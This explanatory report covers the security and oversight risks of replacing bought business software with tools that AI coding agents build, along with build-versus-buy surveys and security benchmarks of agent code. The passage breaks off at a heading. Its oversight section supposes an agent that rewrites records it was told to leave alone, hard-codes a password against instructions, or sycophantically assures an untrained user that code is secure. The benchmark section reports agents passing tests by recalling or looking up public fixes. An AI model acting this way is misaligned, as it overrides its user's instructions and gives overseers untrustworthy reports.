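# Security and alignment risks of internal business software built by AI agents

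## What agent-built internal software is and what assurance it replaces

Companies use many programs that their customers never see, such as those for approving expenses, booking leave and tracking stock. Many firms rent these programs as software as a service (SaaS), where a vendor runs one product on its own machines for all its subscribers. Other firms build in-house tools, which are programs made for their own staff and not sold. Until recently, building one took programmers. A coding agent, an AI system that writes, runs and changes software over many steps with little human input, can now do the programming from a request in plain language.

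In March 2026 the British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) cited anecdotes of developers who had used AI to replace SaaS products within hours, particularly when subscription prices rose or vendors restricted features. The Record's *Vibe coding could reshape SaaS industry and add security risks* reported the agency's view that cheap, "bespoke enough" software could disrupt the SaaS business over several years. Besides the code, a subscription pays for people and procedures that give the customer some reason to trust it, and a firm that cancels its subscription loses them.

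### Who reads the code

People use the phrase "vibe coding" for several different things. In *Managing security risks in vibe coding* (2026), the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security applies it to any generation of code from plain-language instructions, and expects the user to review and correct the output and decide what to approve. Koul's *The VibeSec Reckoning* (2026) defines it by who does it, namely non-technical "citizen builders". An essay in Lawfare defines it as accepting the AI's code without thorough review or manual testing, and trying to fix problems with further prompts. The Lawfare definition is the most useful for thinking about oversight because it is limited to software that no human has thoroughly reviewed.

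It also distinguishes between two people who may type the same request. A professional programmer can read the code an agent returns, notice that a check is missing and send the code back, though a professional who skips the reading is vibe coding too. An employee with no programming experience can only try the result on screen and see whether it seems to work.

Replacing purchased software with agent-built code can be harmless. In The Pragmatic Engineer's *I replaced a $120/year micro-SaaS in 20 minutes with LLM-generated code*, a software professional replaces a subscription service that displayed testimonials on a website. The builder could read the code, and testimonials are public. The same article treats Workday, a large personnel system, as a different sort of purchase because its vendor keeps up with holiday-pay rules in different countries and ensures that payslips comply with local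 regulations. Asking an agent for a payroll screen does not by itself provide that work.

### What stands behind a bought product

The first source of assurance is the vendor's own security staff, who find and repair faults in the product. The vendor can afford them because it spreads the cost across thousands of customers, as INSEAD Knowledge's *Will AI Eat SaaS for Lunch?* points out. Their work does not guarantee that the product is secure. In a speech that accompanied the March warning, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, called manually produced software "consistently vulnerable". He also argued, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *RSA Conference*, that well-trained AI tools could transform this record by writing software that is secure by design. The fair comparison for an agent-built tool is therefore a commercial product with ordinary faults.

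Customers usually cannot inspect a vendor themselves, so they ask for an outside auditor's report. In the United States this is typically a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report. It covers a service provider's controls over customer data (Journal of Accountancy, 2026). A control is a procedure that should prevent or catch a problem, such as closing a departing employee's account on the last day of work. Certified public accountants carry out the examination under standards of the AICPA, their professional body in the United States. According to the US Department of Labor's (2022) comparison of audit types, the auditor judges whether the controls are suitably designed and work in practice, so that they give "reasonable assurance" that the provider met its commitments on security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy.

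A SOC 2 report gives reasonable assurance, which is less than a guarantee, and it covers a company's controls rather than its code. An auditor can confirm that two people approve every change to the product without forming an opinion on whether a particular change introduced a vulnerability. SOC 2 reports also vary in scope. *What Is SOC 2 Compliance?*, by the audit firm Linford & Co, explains that the AICPA supplies criteria and each company designs its own controls to meet them, so two valid reports can look very different, and one may cover security alone. Amato's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* points out that a SOC 2 report is not a certification. ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, does lead to a certificate. arc42's *SOC 2* puts the overlap between the two at about 96% of control objectives, and companies frequently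 pursue both.

The quality of the auditing has also come into question. In Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of 'Fast and Easy' Threaten SOC Credibility*, Sean Linton, who chairs the AICPA's working group on SOC 2, warned that speed may come "at the expense of quality and objectivity". A month later, according to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve, a startup that sells compliance automation, of fabricating SOC 2 and ISO 27001 evidence and sending customers to audit firms that rubber-stamped the reports. In *Delve*, the whistleblower, under the name deepdelver, described becoming "compliant" largely by saving pre-filled forms. Delve disputes the claims and attributes the similarities between reports to standard industry templates, according to Sherry's *The Delve Scandal*. Whoever is right, a customer with a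 SOC 2 report has little way to tell how careful the audit was. The AICPA has responded to such concerns with closer monitoring, starting in June 2026, of the peer reviews of firms that do SOC 2 work, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*.

A penetration test examines the software more directly. Testers attack a system, with permission, to find weaknesses and see how easily they could be exploited. NCSC's *CHECK penetration testing* compares this to a health check at the doctor's. Ministry of Testing's *Penetration testing (Pen testing)* quotes another NCSC comparison, to a financial audit, which fits agent-built internal software better. The finance team tracks the money every day, and the outside auditor checks that the team's process is good enough. On this view, a penetration test checks the work of someone who is already finding and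 fixing faults, and is a poor substitute for that person.

A penetration test is also limited to a fixed period and an agreed scope, and the testers deliver findings and recommendations, not repairs, according to the consultancy GRC Solutions. *What is a penetration test?* (lesley2224, 2023) calls the result a snapshot of the systems on the day. A vendor that has passed a SOC 2 or ISO 27001 audit may never have commissioned a test. LRQA, which sells penetration tests, lists them as recommended but not required under both standards in its *Essential Guide to Penetration Testing* (2025).

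SaaS customers also benefit from each other's fault reports. When one customer reports a fault, the vendor can fix the shared product for every customer, including those who never noticed the problem. For software in general, a public register called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) gives each publicly disclosed vulnerability a number so that everyone can refer to it unambiguously. Many of the organisations that assign these numbers are vendors covering their own products. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), they should disclose a vulnerability if it could cause significant harm or if anyone besides them or the supplier has to act on it. But the programme is voluntary and requires no particular disclosure policy, so a vendor outside it may fix a vulnerability on its own servers without telling anyone. A fault in a shared product also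 exposes all its customers at once until the vendor fixes it.

The last form of assurance is the contract, which lets the customer hold the vendor to account on the terms they agreed. According to INSEAD Knowledge, this transfer of risk is a primary reason companies buy business software. The customer can recover some of its losses through the contract after a leak, but the contract does not prevent the leak.

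### An expense tool, before and after

Suppose a company of 300 people pays for an expense-approval product. Staff upload receipts, managers approve the claims, and finance pays them. The price goes up, the product cannot handle the company's project codes, and a finance analyst who does not read code asks a coding agent for a replacement. After a few days of prompting, the new tool accepts claims, sends them to managers and produces a payment file for the bank. The company cancels its subscription. Unless somebody decides otherwise, the following now happens to the work that came with the product.

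| What came with the product | Who does it for the analyst's tool |
|---|---|
| Security staff | Nobody, if the IT department does not know the tool exists. The analyst can ask the agent to look for faults but cannot judge the answer. |
| Outside audit | Nobody audits the tool as a product. If the company undergoes an audit of its own, the tool may or may not fall within its scope. |
| Penetration test | Nobody, until the company commissions one. |
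| Repairs prompted by other customers | Nobody, since there are no other customers. The analyst has to notice each fault and get the agent to mend it. |
| Contract | The company bears the loss itself, apart from anything it can recover under its terms with the agent's provider. |

The company has also gained the source code, which the old vendor probably never showed it, and can change the tool overnight. It can have the tool penetration-tested whenever it likes, because there is no supplier to ask for permission. *Vulnerability and penetration testing*, the British government's guidance for its own digital services, tells teams to get a supplier's explicit consent before they include its software in a test. The tool is in principle easier to oversee than the vendor's product was, but the people who could oversee it have not been told to, and the person in charge of it does not know how.

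That same guidance calls for a third-party test before a service uses real user data. By that standard, the analyst's tool would need one before anyone entered a real claim. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security places an internal tool that uses no sensitive data at the lower end of the risk scale, and software that handles secrets or personal information higher up. An expense system belongs higher up even though it is internal, because it holds bank details and sends the bank payment instructions.

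The arrangement may fail first at maintenance. *What you can't vibe code* (2026) describes a team that replaced Linear, a commercial work-tracking product, with a vibe-coded tool, then went back to Linear because maintaining the tool took time from the team's actual work. One anecdote cannot show how often this happens, but it does show that a tool can require work that isn't apparent when it first runs. The expense tool would need maintenance when tax rules change, the bank alters its file format, or the analyst leaves.

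### Three faults the tool could have

A vulnerability is a fault that lets someone read, change or stop something they should not be able to. Three types matter most for this kind of tool.

Broken access control means that the software fails to check whether a user is allowed to do what they ask it to do. For example, an employee logs in to the expense tool with their own account, then opens a colleague's claims or approves their own. MITRE's *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A01:2025* groups 40 entries from CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration), the standard catalogue of such weaknesses, under this heading. Two of them apply to the expense tool. With missing authorization (CWE-862), the tool approves a claim without checking who asked. With incorrect authorization (CWE-863), it checks that the person is a manager but not that they manage the employee who filed the claim. The analyst would easily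 overlook either flaw, because people testing their own tools mostly do what they are supposed to do, and the tool handles those actions correctly.

Injection happens when software treats text that a user typed as an instruction. If the tool puts the text from the expense form's "purpose of trip" box directly into a database command, a hostile entry could alter the records. This is called SQL injection, after the language programs use to query databases. In cross-site scripting, the entry instead runs as code in the browser of the manager who opens the claim.

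An authentication failure happens earlier, when the software does not properly establish who the user is. The tool might accept a typed staff number as proof of identity, or keep a user logged in long after the session should have expired. Even correct rules about who may approve what don't help if the tool applies them to the wrong person.

The best-known ranking of these weaknesses comes from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security. For the 2025 edition of its Top 10 list of web application risks, OWASP (2025) chose eight categories using test data from more than 2.8 million applications and two from a survey of practitioners. Broken access control is first, injection fifth and authentication failures seventh. On average, 3.73% of the applications tested had at least one of the weaknesses in the access control group. Cryptographic failures were slightly more common,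 at 3.80%, but rank fourth because OWASP also weighs how easily attackers can exploit a weakness and how much damage follows. Within injection, it describes cross-site scripting as frequent but low in impact, and SQL injection as infrequent but high in impact. OWASP thinks that standardised login frameworks are reducing authentication failures, which is a reason for the analyst to connect the tool to the company's existing login system rather than let the agent invent one.

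These figures cover web applications in general, so they are a baseline and not a measure of coding agents. OWASP also acknowledges that its data largely reflect what the industry can test for automatically. The data probably miss some access control faults, because a scanner has no record of a company's own rules, such as one that lets managers approve claims only from their own teams.

CVE is even less help with in-house tools, because the CVE Program advises against assigning numbers to vulnerabilities in products that were never publicly available. If the expense tool lets staff approve their own claims, no public record of the flaw will ever appear, and CVE counts will not include it however many firms have the same problem. Public code libraries are the exception. Agents often build on them, and a vulnerability in one can get a number and a public notice. Someone at the company then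 has to know that the tool uses the library, see the notice and install the repaired version, which the old vendor had staff to do.

### Oversight, and two ways of going wrong

Oversight is the ability of people other than the author to see, understand, stop and correct what software does. The expense tool does badly on all four. If the analyst never mentioned it to the IT department, it is shadow IT, and the people best able to judge it cannot see it. The analyst sees it daily but does not understand it. Stopping it may require a password that only the analyst has, and correcting it means asking an agent for another change that nobody reads. It is also unclear whether the analyst or the agent counts as the author. If the agent does, the analyst is the only overseer.

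An overseer needs to catch both security faults and alignment faults. A security fault is in the code, which permits harm whatever anyone intended. An alignment fault is in the conduct of the agent, which did something other than what its user wanted. Suppose the analyst asks for a link that opens the claims list without a login, and the agent provides it. The agent did as it was told, but the tool has a security fault because anyone with the link can open the claims. Now suppose the analyst tells the agent to leave last year's records alone, and the agent rewrites them anyway because a report will not load. That is an alignment fault, though the finished code may contain no vulnerability. The CVE Program defines a vulnerability by whether someone can exploit a weakness or violate a security policy, and conditions with no security impact should not count, so this second fault would fall outside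 the definition even if the tool were public.

A security fault can also be an alignment fault, as when an agent told to keep the bank password out of the code puts it there to get the connection working. Other cases are harder to classify. The analyst never asked for a check that stops people approving their own claims, but would certainly have wanted one. It seems better to call an agent "misaligned" only when it pursues something its users or developers did not intend, and to treat a missing check as bad workmanship if the agent merely failed to think of it. If every unspoken wish counted, almost any security fault would be an alignment fault and the distinction would stop being useful.

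Sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with their users, is close to that line. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security warns that an agent that reinforces the user's expectations can produce weak code and leave the user unaware of the risks. It advises asking questions that do not hint at the preferred answer. But the analyst might naturally ask, "The approvals are secure now, aren't they?", and someone who cannot read the code has little way to check a yes. A code scanner might find the open link to the claims list, but to find out that the agent rewrote last year's records, someone would need to know what the analyst had asked for and have a log of what the agent did.

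## Surveys of how many firms build instead of buy

The company with the expense tool cancelled its subscription and lost everything that came with it. Many firms that "build instead of buy" do something less drastic. They may replace one function of a product and keep paying for the rest, build a tool of a kind they never bought, or write a new front end (the screens that staff use) and leave the records in the bought system.

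These kinds of building affect oversight differently. When a firm builds a new front end, the vendor still stores and maintains the records, though the new screens may show them to the wrong people. A firm that builds something it never bought loses no assurance, but it has one more program to look after. Surveys often count several of these cases together.

### Retool's survey of 817 builders

The figures closest to the question come from a late 2025 survey of 817 people by Retool, a company that sells a platform for building internal tools. McKeon's *The build vs. buy shift* reports that 35% had replaced at least one SaaS tool with a custom build and 78% expected to build more of their own tools in 2026. In the year before the survey, 60% had built something outside the IT department's oversight, and 25% did so frequently.

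The respondents were more technical and more senior than typical office workers. Software engineers and developers made up 36%, operations staff 12%, product managers 10% and finance staff 4%. Of all respondents, 64% were senior managers or above.

McKeon paraphrases the survey questions instead of printing them, and the paraphrases vary. In one place he writes that 35% of teams have "replaced functionality of at least one SaaS tool", which could mean they stopped using a single function, and elsewhere that they have replaced the tool itself. The 60% figure is also described inconsistently. In a chart caption it covers "tools, workflows, or automation", which could include a small script that copies rows between spreadsheets, but the press release from Retool (2026) calls all of it software.

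The percentages for each kind of product are ambiguous too. They are 35% for workflow automation, 33% for internal admin tools, 29% for reporting dashboards, 25% for customer relationship management (CRM) systems, 25% for form builders, 23% for project tracking and 21% for customer support. McKeon describes these as tools "at risk for replacement", but another Retool article gives the same percentages for tools that teams are already replacing. The percentages add up to 191%. If they were shares of all 817 respondents, and only 35% of respondents had replaced anything, those who had would have replaced more than five of the seven kinds on average. The percentages seem more likely to be shares of a smaller group, or to include tools that people only thought they might replace.

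Retool's choice of respondents probably raises the figures. McKeon describes the sample as builders "including Retool customers", without giving the customers' share. Someone who pays for a tool-building platform has already decided to build, so a sample with many such people will overstate how common replacement is in the economy. Retool nevertheless wrote "35% of enterprises" in the headline of its press release. Retool also benefits from both main findings, since the 35% suggests that firms are moving toward building their own tools and the 60% suggests that they need a platform their IT department can supervise. This doesn't mean that Retool misreported the answers. The 60% is a share of builders, not of employees or firms.

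AI may not have written the replacements, either. Of the respondents, 51% had used AI to build software that their teams were using. Of those, 72% had AI write pieces of code for larger projects, and 31% built whole applications by prompting. The people who built whole applications make up about 16% of the full sample and most closely resemble the analyst in the example, though they may have read the code.

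One strength of the survey is that Retool asked the builders themselves, since a head of IT cannot report tools that nobody has mentioned to the IT department. Those who had gone around IT gave practical reasons: 31% could build faster than IT, 25% found that existing SaaS products fell short, and 18% thought IT's process was too slow. Just over half had built automated workflows, internal tools or dashboards, and about three in ten had built data pipelines or database structures, which can affect records that other staff rely on.

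In a March poll of technology companies by the accounting and consulting firm EY (2026), technology leaders put the share of department-level AI initiatives without formal approval or oversight at 52%. EY counted initiatives while Retool counted people, and an "AI initiative" need not involve building software, so neither figure confirms the other. Both suggest that unapproved work is common where people already use AI heavily.

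### What wider surveys counted

Several later surveys drew respondents from outside a single vendor's network. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports the annual survey by the consultancy McKinsey. EY (2026) published a poll of American executives in July. *The Hidden Moat* (Kirkpatrick, 2026), an analyst's note for the research firm Futurum, describes a survey of IT decision makers by ETR, another research firm. The newest is Appian's *New Survey Uncovers an "Aloneware" Crisis* (2026), which Hale (2026) covered for TechRadar on 23 November in *Some people get so excited about ‘free’ software*.

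| Survey | Who answered | What the main figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Tinkoff and colleagues | 1,719 people in 97 countries, May to June 2026 | 32% said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build it with coding agents |
| EY | 534 US senior leaders, April to May 2026 | 87% of those at organisations investing in AI had deployed or were piloting programmes to build internal software with AI |
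| Kirkpatrick, on ETR | 152 IT decision makers, February 2026 | Typically 50% to 70% in each category of software reported no meaningful change in vendor strategy |
| Appian | 200 UK technology leaders at large firms, October 2026 | 79% spent at least a tenth of their innovation budget on isolated applications |

McKinsey's survey is the best of these on coding agents specifically, and McKinsey sells advice rather than a platform for building software. The survey weights answers by each country's share of the world economy. Its 32% figure counts purchases that were never made, so a respondent could qualify without having cancelled anything, and a single feature is enough. The share was highest in technology (41%) and healthcare (39%, from only 47 respondents), compared with 19% in insurance and 17% in the public and social sector.

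TechTarget's *Survey* (2026) seems to show the opposite trend in healthcare, reporting that providers and insurers increasingly buy AI technology instead of building it. Big companies in general still prefer to build their core AI systems themselves, according to UBS research summarised in August in 赵's *瑞银企业调研：AI支出依旧强劲*. Both findings are about AI systems, so neither is much evidence about whether firms are replacing ordinary business software. A hospital could, for example, buy its AI from a vendor and then use it to write a rota tool.

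EY's 87% is high partly because it counts pilots as well as finished deployments, and includes new software whether or not it replaced anything. EY's respondents were also unusually positive about AI, with 98% of those at organisations investing in it reporting a positive return. In the McKinsey survey, only 37% attributed any of their organisation's operating profit to AI. The questions differ, but the gap is a reason to doubt that EY's respondents are typical of firms in general. Even so, 72% of the EY executives reported challenges that slowed their in-house AI-built software, and 34% named a greater risk of shadow IT as a barrier.

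Appian, which sells process automation software, coined "aloneware" for applications that people build in isolation and that others then struggle to understand, integrate or maintain. Business Quarter's *AI software development creates mounting maintenance costs* (2026) reports that 71% of Appian's respondents also found that AI sped up the building of an application but slowed the work of getting it into production. The 79% figure covers spending on developing, integrating, maintaining and repairing these applications, so it doesn't isolate the cost of upkeep. It also doesn't measure replacement.

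The best check on these samples is *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a US Census Bureau working paper that uses nationally representative data from November 2025 to January 2026. It finds that 18% of American firms used AI in a business function. Weighted by employment, the figure is 32%, because large firms use AI more. The bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts overall use between 17% and 20% from December to May.

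The share of firms that use AI limits how many can be replacing products with AI-written code, unless staff do so without telling whoever answers the survey. As an illustration, if McKinsey's 32% held for the 18% of American firms that use AI, about 6% of all American firms would have passed up a purchase in this way, far less than a third. The true number could be quite different, since McKinsey's respondents lean towards large organisations, with 36% working at ones that have over $1 billion in annual revenue.

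### Firms that have named what they replaced

The clearest replacement of a core system in LeadDev's *Developers on the frontline of the SaaS replacement wave* (2026) is at 6AM City, a media publisher that built its own AI-powered CRM and estimates that it saves $100,000 a month. Warp, which makes a development environment for coding agents, replaced the hosted services behind its marketing site and its documentation. The documentation took perhaps two days of work, and the chief executive puts the savings from cancelled subscriptions at over $10,000 a year. Warp has an interest in showing that agents can do this, and neither service is a core business system like payroll.

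Klarna, the payments company, is the most famous example but a less clear one. In late 2024 it revealed that it was dropping several SaaS providers, including Workday and Salesforce, for a lighter set of systems, which it may not have written itself. DmarcDkim.com, a cybersecurity startup in Berlin, dropped roughly ten SaaS products without writing replacements. It now runs open-source programs on its own servers, and its founder deliberately leaves maintenance of the software itself to the open-source projects.

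Other firms have dropped only a few apps, or none so far. TechTarget's *SaaSpocalypse?* reports that the consultancy Ducker Carlisle dropped several translation, market-data and meeting-recording apps as part of changes that cut its costs by 3%, or $1 million a year. At Block, a financial technology company, the finance team was reviewing tools it might eliminate but had not yet dropped any. An engineer at a Fortune 100 company wrote a tool that finds wasted cloud spending. The company might once have bought such a tool, but this one has not replaced anything so far.

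Retool's examples range from rebuilding a vendor's product to adding a screen on top of existing software. Harmonic, a startup-discovery platform, rebuilt a $20,000-a-year product because the vendor's support was slow. ClickUp, a productivity software company, built six AI tools and cut its spending on automation software by $200,000 a year, but it still uses Salesforce and Zendesk, which the tools connect to. Neo4j, a database company, built a new front end for tracking contract renewals on top of its Salesforce data, without replacing any system of record.

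All three built on Retool, so they depend on a vendor for the underlying platform. Retool advertises access controls, audit logs and SOC 2 compliance. A tool built on it has more built-in safeguards than the analyst's expense tool, although the builder still has to supply the company's own approval rules. Firms that build on such a platform keep some of the assurance that came with a software subscription, but the surveys do not separate them from firms that build from scratch with a coding agent.

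### How far replacement will go

People who expect broad replacement can point to the number of firms that have already started and to executives' expectations. In the July EY poll, 95% of leaders at organisations investing in AI thought their relationship with traditional software vendors would change within five years. Angie Jones, a vice president of engineering at Block, told TechTarget that if a new tool takes a day to make, there may be no need to maintain it, because the firm can build it again when it stops working properly. This would remove one of the main reasons for renting software. Rebuilding works best for tools that hold no records of their own, such as dashboards, because a replacement for something like a payroll system would still have to read ten years of payslips correctly.

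Moving existing records is also the main obstacle in LeadDev's interviews. Felix Godbout, an infrastructure consultant, said the hard part is often getting data out of a closed product, and that forms and automated processes elsewhere in the company then break. Klarna's chief executive has called the cost of switching data one of the big challenges, and thinks SaaS will face a real threat once somebody solves it.

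The ETR survey is the strongest evidence that replacement has so far been marginal. In 10 of its 12 categories, firms that changed anything mostly switched from one SaaS vendor to another, and in CRM two-thirds of respondents reported no meaningful vendor change. Respondents cited AI in 67% of decisions to add something alongside an existing product and 62% of partial replacements, but in only 26% of full replacements. "AI" in these answers seems to include assistants that firms bought, so even the 26% may overstate in-house building. Firms that cancel a product also don't necessarily build a replacement. In a Software Finder survey of 1,008 American professionals, reported by MarketingProfs, 38% said their firm had cancelled or downgraded older SaaS products in 2025. 21% said it had replaced some with "AI-native tools", a description that also fits products from newer vendors.

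Kirkpatrick goes further and argues that if AI were about to replace business software at scale, the market would be shrinking. The market is still growing. Forrester's *SaaS as we know it is dead* forecasts growth from $318 billion in 2025 to $576 billion in 2029, and Columbus' *Software isn't dying, it's being repriced* notes that Salesforce reported its strongest quarter in four years just after McKinsey published its 32% figure. But growth does not rule out replacement, because vendors can raise prices while customers drop functions, and decisions not to buy slow growth before they cause a decline. The Information's *Why the SaaSpocalypse Isn’t Over For Workday* takes roughly this view, that AI seems unlikely to replace such systems completely but may limit their growth.

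Futurum also has an interest here, opposite to Retool's. Kirkpatrick's recommendations are largely for SaaS vendors, and the note cites a Futurum survey in which 65.9% of buyers put a main platform first when they purchase applications. Two weeks later, Futurum Group's *Enterprises Maintain 56% Build-In-House Preference Despite SaaS Strengths* (2026) reported from the same survey of 830 decision makers that 56.0% prefer to build most applications themselves. The results are compatible because the first concerns how firms arrange the software they buy, not whether they buy it. The share preferring to build was 56.6% half a year earlier, which suggests that many firms favoured building for reasons that predate the latest agents. More relevant to oversight, 53.3% of organisations said that between 20% and 40% of their non-IT staff now create or modify applications with simplified or plain-language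 tools.

On present evidence, the narrower view looks right for core systems. Even Retool advises firms to keep buying their main CRM, staff records system and ERP (enterprise resource planning) software, which typically runs accounts and stock. However, the ETR survey dates from February 2026 and covers the preceding year, so it may already understate what firms do with newer agents.

A tool outside a firm's core software can still do serious damage. Retool lists tools that process refunds, manage user accounts, approve budgets and control permissions among good candidates for building in-house. Vendors may lose little business when firms build these tools themselves, but a fault in one could send money to the wrong person or give a former employee access to the accounts.

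## Controlled tests of the code that agents write

Researchers can use surveys to count the refund and approval tools that firms build, but not the faults in them. To find out how often agents write faulty code, they give several agents the same programming job and then try to break the resulting programs.

### How a security test works

Suppose researchers test an agent on the analyst's expense tool. They write a fixed description of the claims form and the approval steps, and the agent writes the program. Functional tests then check that the program works as described, for example that a claim reaches the right manager. Security tests check that it rejects requests it should not allow, such as one employee's request to see another's claims. Researchers call a published set of such tasks and tests a benchmark. Two of the main ones, BaxBench and SusVibes, count a program as a success only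 if it passes both kinds of test, because a program that did nothing would be perfectly secure.

A successful attack shows that the program has a vulnerability, but a program that resists every attack may still have one that nobody wrote a test for. The share of programs that pass is therefore an upper bound on the share that are secure.

The true share of secure programs can be a good deal lower than a benchmark reports. In *AutoBaxBuilder*, von Arx, Mündler and colleagues (2025) ran two sets of security tests on the same programs. They started from BaxBench, a benchmark in which AI models write the back end of a web application, the part that runs on the server and handles the data. Human experts wrote BaxBench's security tests, which attack each program. Von Arx and colleagues had GPT-5 write a new set for the same 28 applications, and more than twice as many programs failed it. They checked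 all 71 new tests by hand and found only one unsound. But the new set missed 164 insecure programs that the experts' tests had caught, so neither set was complete.

Static analysis takes fewer resources. It automatically searches the code for known fault patterns without running it. It can flag harmless code and miss real faults, so its pass rates can be too low or too high.

### BaxBench and AutoBaxBench

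Claude 4.5 Sonnet performed best of the late-2025 models that von Arx and colleagues tested. On BaxBench, 81% of its programs worked, and 60% both worked and withstood the attacks. On AutoBaxBench, a set of 40 new applications that the researchers generated with their method, 83% worked, and 36% both worked and withstood the attacks. On the ten hardest applications, 25% did both. AutoBaxBench's machine-written tests are stricter, so the drop from 60% to 36% doesn't necessarily mean that the new applications are harder to secure.

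*Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (October 2026) reports a more recent BaxBench run. Without any security guidance, 26 of 28 applications worked, and 17 of those were also secure. In another run, an agent received security requirements while it worked, and 16 of 19 working applications were secure. The secure share of working applications was higher with guidance, at 84% against 65%, but there was one fewer secure application in total. The runs also used different frameworks (ready-made foundations for web applications), so the guidance may not explain the difference.

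The choice of framework can affect security more than the choice of agent. In *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, Ong and Vikati (2026) had Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4 build the same web application, with logins, file uploads and administrator controls, then ran 33 attacks against the finished code. Most of the difference in scores came from the frameworks. A firm that tells its staff which framework to use may therefore get some protection whichever agent they use.

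### SusVibes, and features that people once got wrong

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SusVibes, a benchmark in which agents add a feature to a large existing program rather than write an application from scratch, as in BaxBench. The researchers built the tasks from the histories of open-source projects. They found cases where maintainers had repaired a vulnerability, went back to the version before the repair, deleted the feature that contained the vulnerability, and asked an agent to write the feature again from a description that did not mention it. For the security tests, they used the tests that the maintainers had added with the repair, after checking them and revising some.

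The benchmark has 186 such tasks. In the original experiments, SWE-agent running Claude 4 Sonnet wrote working code for 57.0% of them, but code that was also secure for only 11.8%. When the researchers told it which type of vulnerability to avoid, the share that was both working and secure rose only to 15.1%.

Those results are now out of date. Endor Labs, a software security company, runs an extended version with 200 tasks, and its *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* (2026) lists results from February onwards. *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026) compares the newer models as of September. The first four rows below come from Haynes, and the last two come from Endor Labs' tests in April and February.

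| Model and agent | Working | Working and secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 87% | 37% | 43% |
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 82% | 34% | 42% |
| Opus 5 in Claude Code | 74% | 32% | 44% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 68% | 20% | 30% |
| GPT-5.5 in Cursor | 85% | 24% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 in SWE-agent | 55% | 8% | 14% |

The share of working code that is also secure has roughly tripled since the February test. Opus 5 was already at about 44% before the two newest models, which Haynes describes as a step up from about 30% to about 42%. Fable 5.1 produces secure code more often than Opus 5 mainly because more of its code works.

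One task resembles the open link to the claims list in the expense example. The home automation program Home Assistant once served its error log to anyone on the network without requiring a login, and the log could contain sensitive information. *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 was the only agent to write that feature securely. While reading the existing code, it found that pages served this way skip the login check. A person trying the feature would have seen the log appear whether or not the code was secure.

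Since the repairs are public, an agent can also pass by remembering one from its training data or looking it up. Endor Labs has an AI model judge suspicious cases and removes the confirmed ones from the scores. This lowered Opus 5's score from 46.4% to 32.4% and Fable 5.1's from 41.3% to 37.4%, while Compagna (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra on Codex*, reports no confirmed cases for Astra. The lower scores are the relevant ones for in-house tools, because nobody has published a repair for a firm's own expense system. In June, Endor Labs' *Recall not reasoning* acknowledged that errors in the security scoring and undetected cheating had inflated some earlier results.

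Endor Labs sells a product that it describes as the security harness coding agents are missing, so its business benefits when agents score low. But most of the tests come from the projects' maintainers, which limits how much that interest could affect the results.

A bigger problem is that people may misread the scores. Every SusVibes task is a feature that human programmers first wrote insecurely, so those programmers would have scored zero on the same tests. Fable 5.1's 37.4% measures how it does on tasks where people are known to have made a security mistake. It does not mean that 63% of everything the agent writes is insecure or broken, or that the agent is worse than a vendor's staff. Endor Labs' version is easier than the analyst's situation in one respect, because its instructions ask the agent to follow security best practices.

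Functional tests don't distinguish secure code from insecure code. Fable 5.1 produced 156 working features, of which 67 were secure, and someone would have to review all 156 to find out which. Haynes estimates that this review would cost $7,800, assuming half an hour per feature at $100 an hour, compared with $672 for the agent's work.

### Faults that spread from one tool to the next

An agent that works where a firm keeps its internal tools can read the existing ones before it writes a new one. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues at ETH Zurich, 2026) tested whether faults in existing code lead agents to write similar ones.

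The researchers ran two experiments. The first used 96 back-end tasks (24 applications, each in four frameworks). The agent had to build a new application in a folder that already held up to five finished ones, which it didn't need for the task. The researchers had made a secure and an insecure version of every finished application and checked that both worked, so they could give an agent the same task with secure applications in the folder, insecure ones or none. GLM 5.3, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each attempted every task three times under each condition.

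Insecure neighbouring applications lowered the share of applications that were both correct and secure by 3.4 percentage points on average, compared with an empty folder. The drop ranged from 2.1 points for Opus 5 to 4.5 for GLM 5.3. Secure neighbours raised the share by 4.4 points on average, and by 9.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These effects are modest, but nobody had told the agents to look at the other applications.

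In the second experiment, the agents had to rely on the surrounding code. Sun and colleagues took 20 places in five widely used C and C++ projects where the code once had a memory-safety fault, which lets a program read or write memory that it shouldn't. They blanked out the code at each place and asked an agent to fill it in. Each task had two versions, identical except that similar code elsewhere in the project contained the necessary safety check in one and lacked it in the other. The researchers added Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra to the first three models, and each agent made five attempts at each task.

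The five models wrote secure code more often in secure surroundings than in insecure ones, by an average of 35.4 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol had the widest gap, with 91.0% secure code in secure surroundings and 42.0% in insecure ones. The narrowest gap was 25.0 points.

Since the two tasks in a pair differ only in the nearby code, that code must cause the gap. The gap would probably be smaller in an ordinary programming job, because Sun and colleagues chose places with closely similar code nearby. They did this because an agent can't copy a fault from code unrelated to its task. They started with 1,507 known vulnerabilities and ended with 20. The tasks also had no neutral version, so the 35.4-point gap combines the harm from bad examples with the help from good ones. In this experiment, an agent's code counted as correct if the project still compiled, which is a much weaker check than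 the functional tests in the first experiment.

#### What instructions changed

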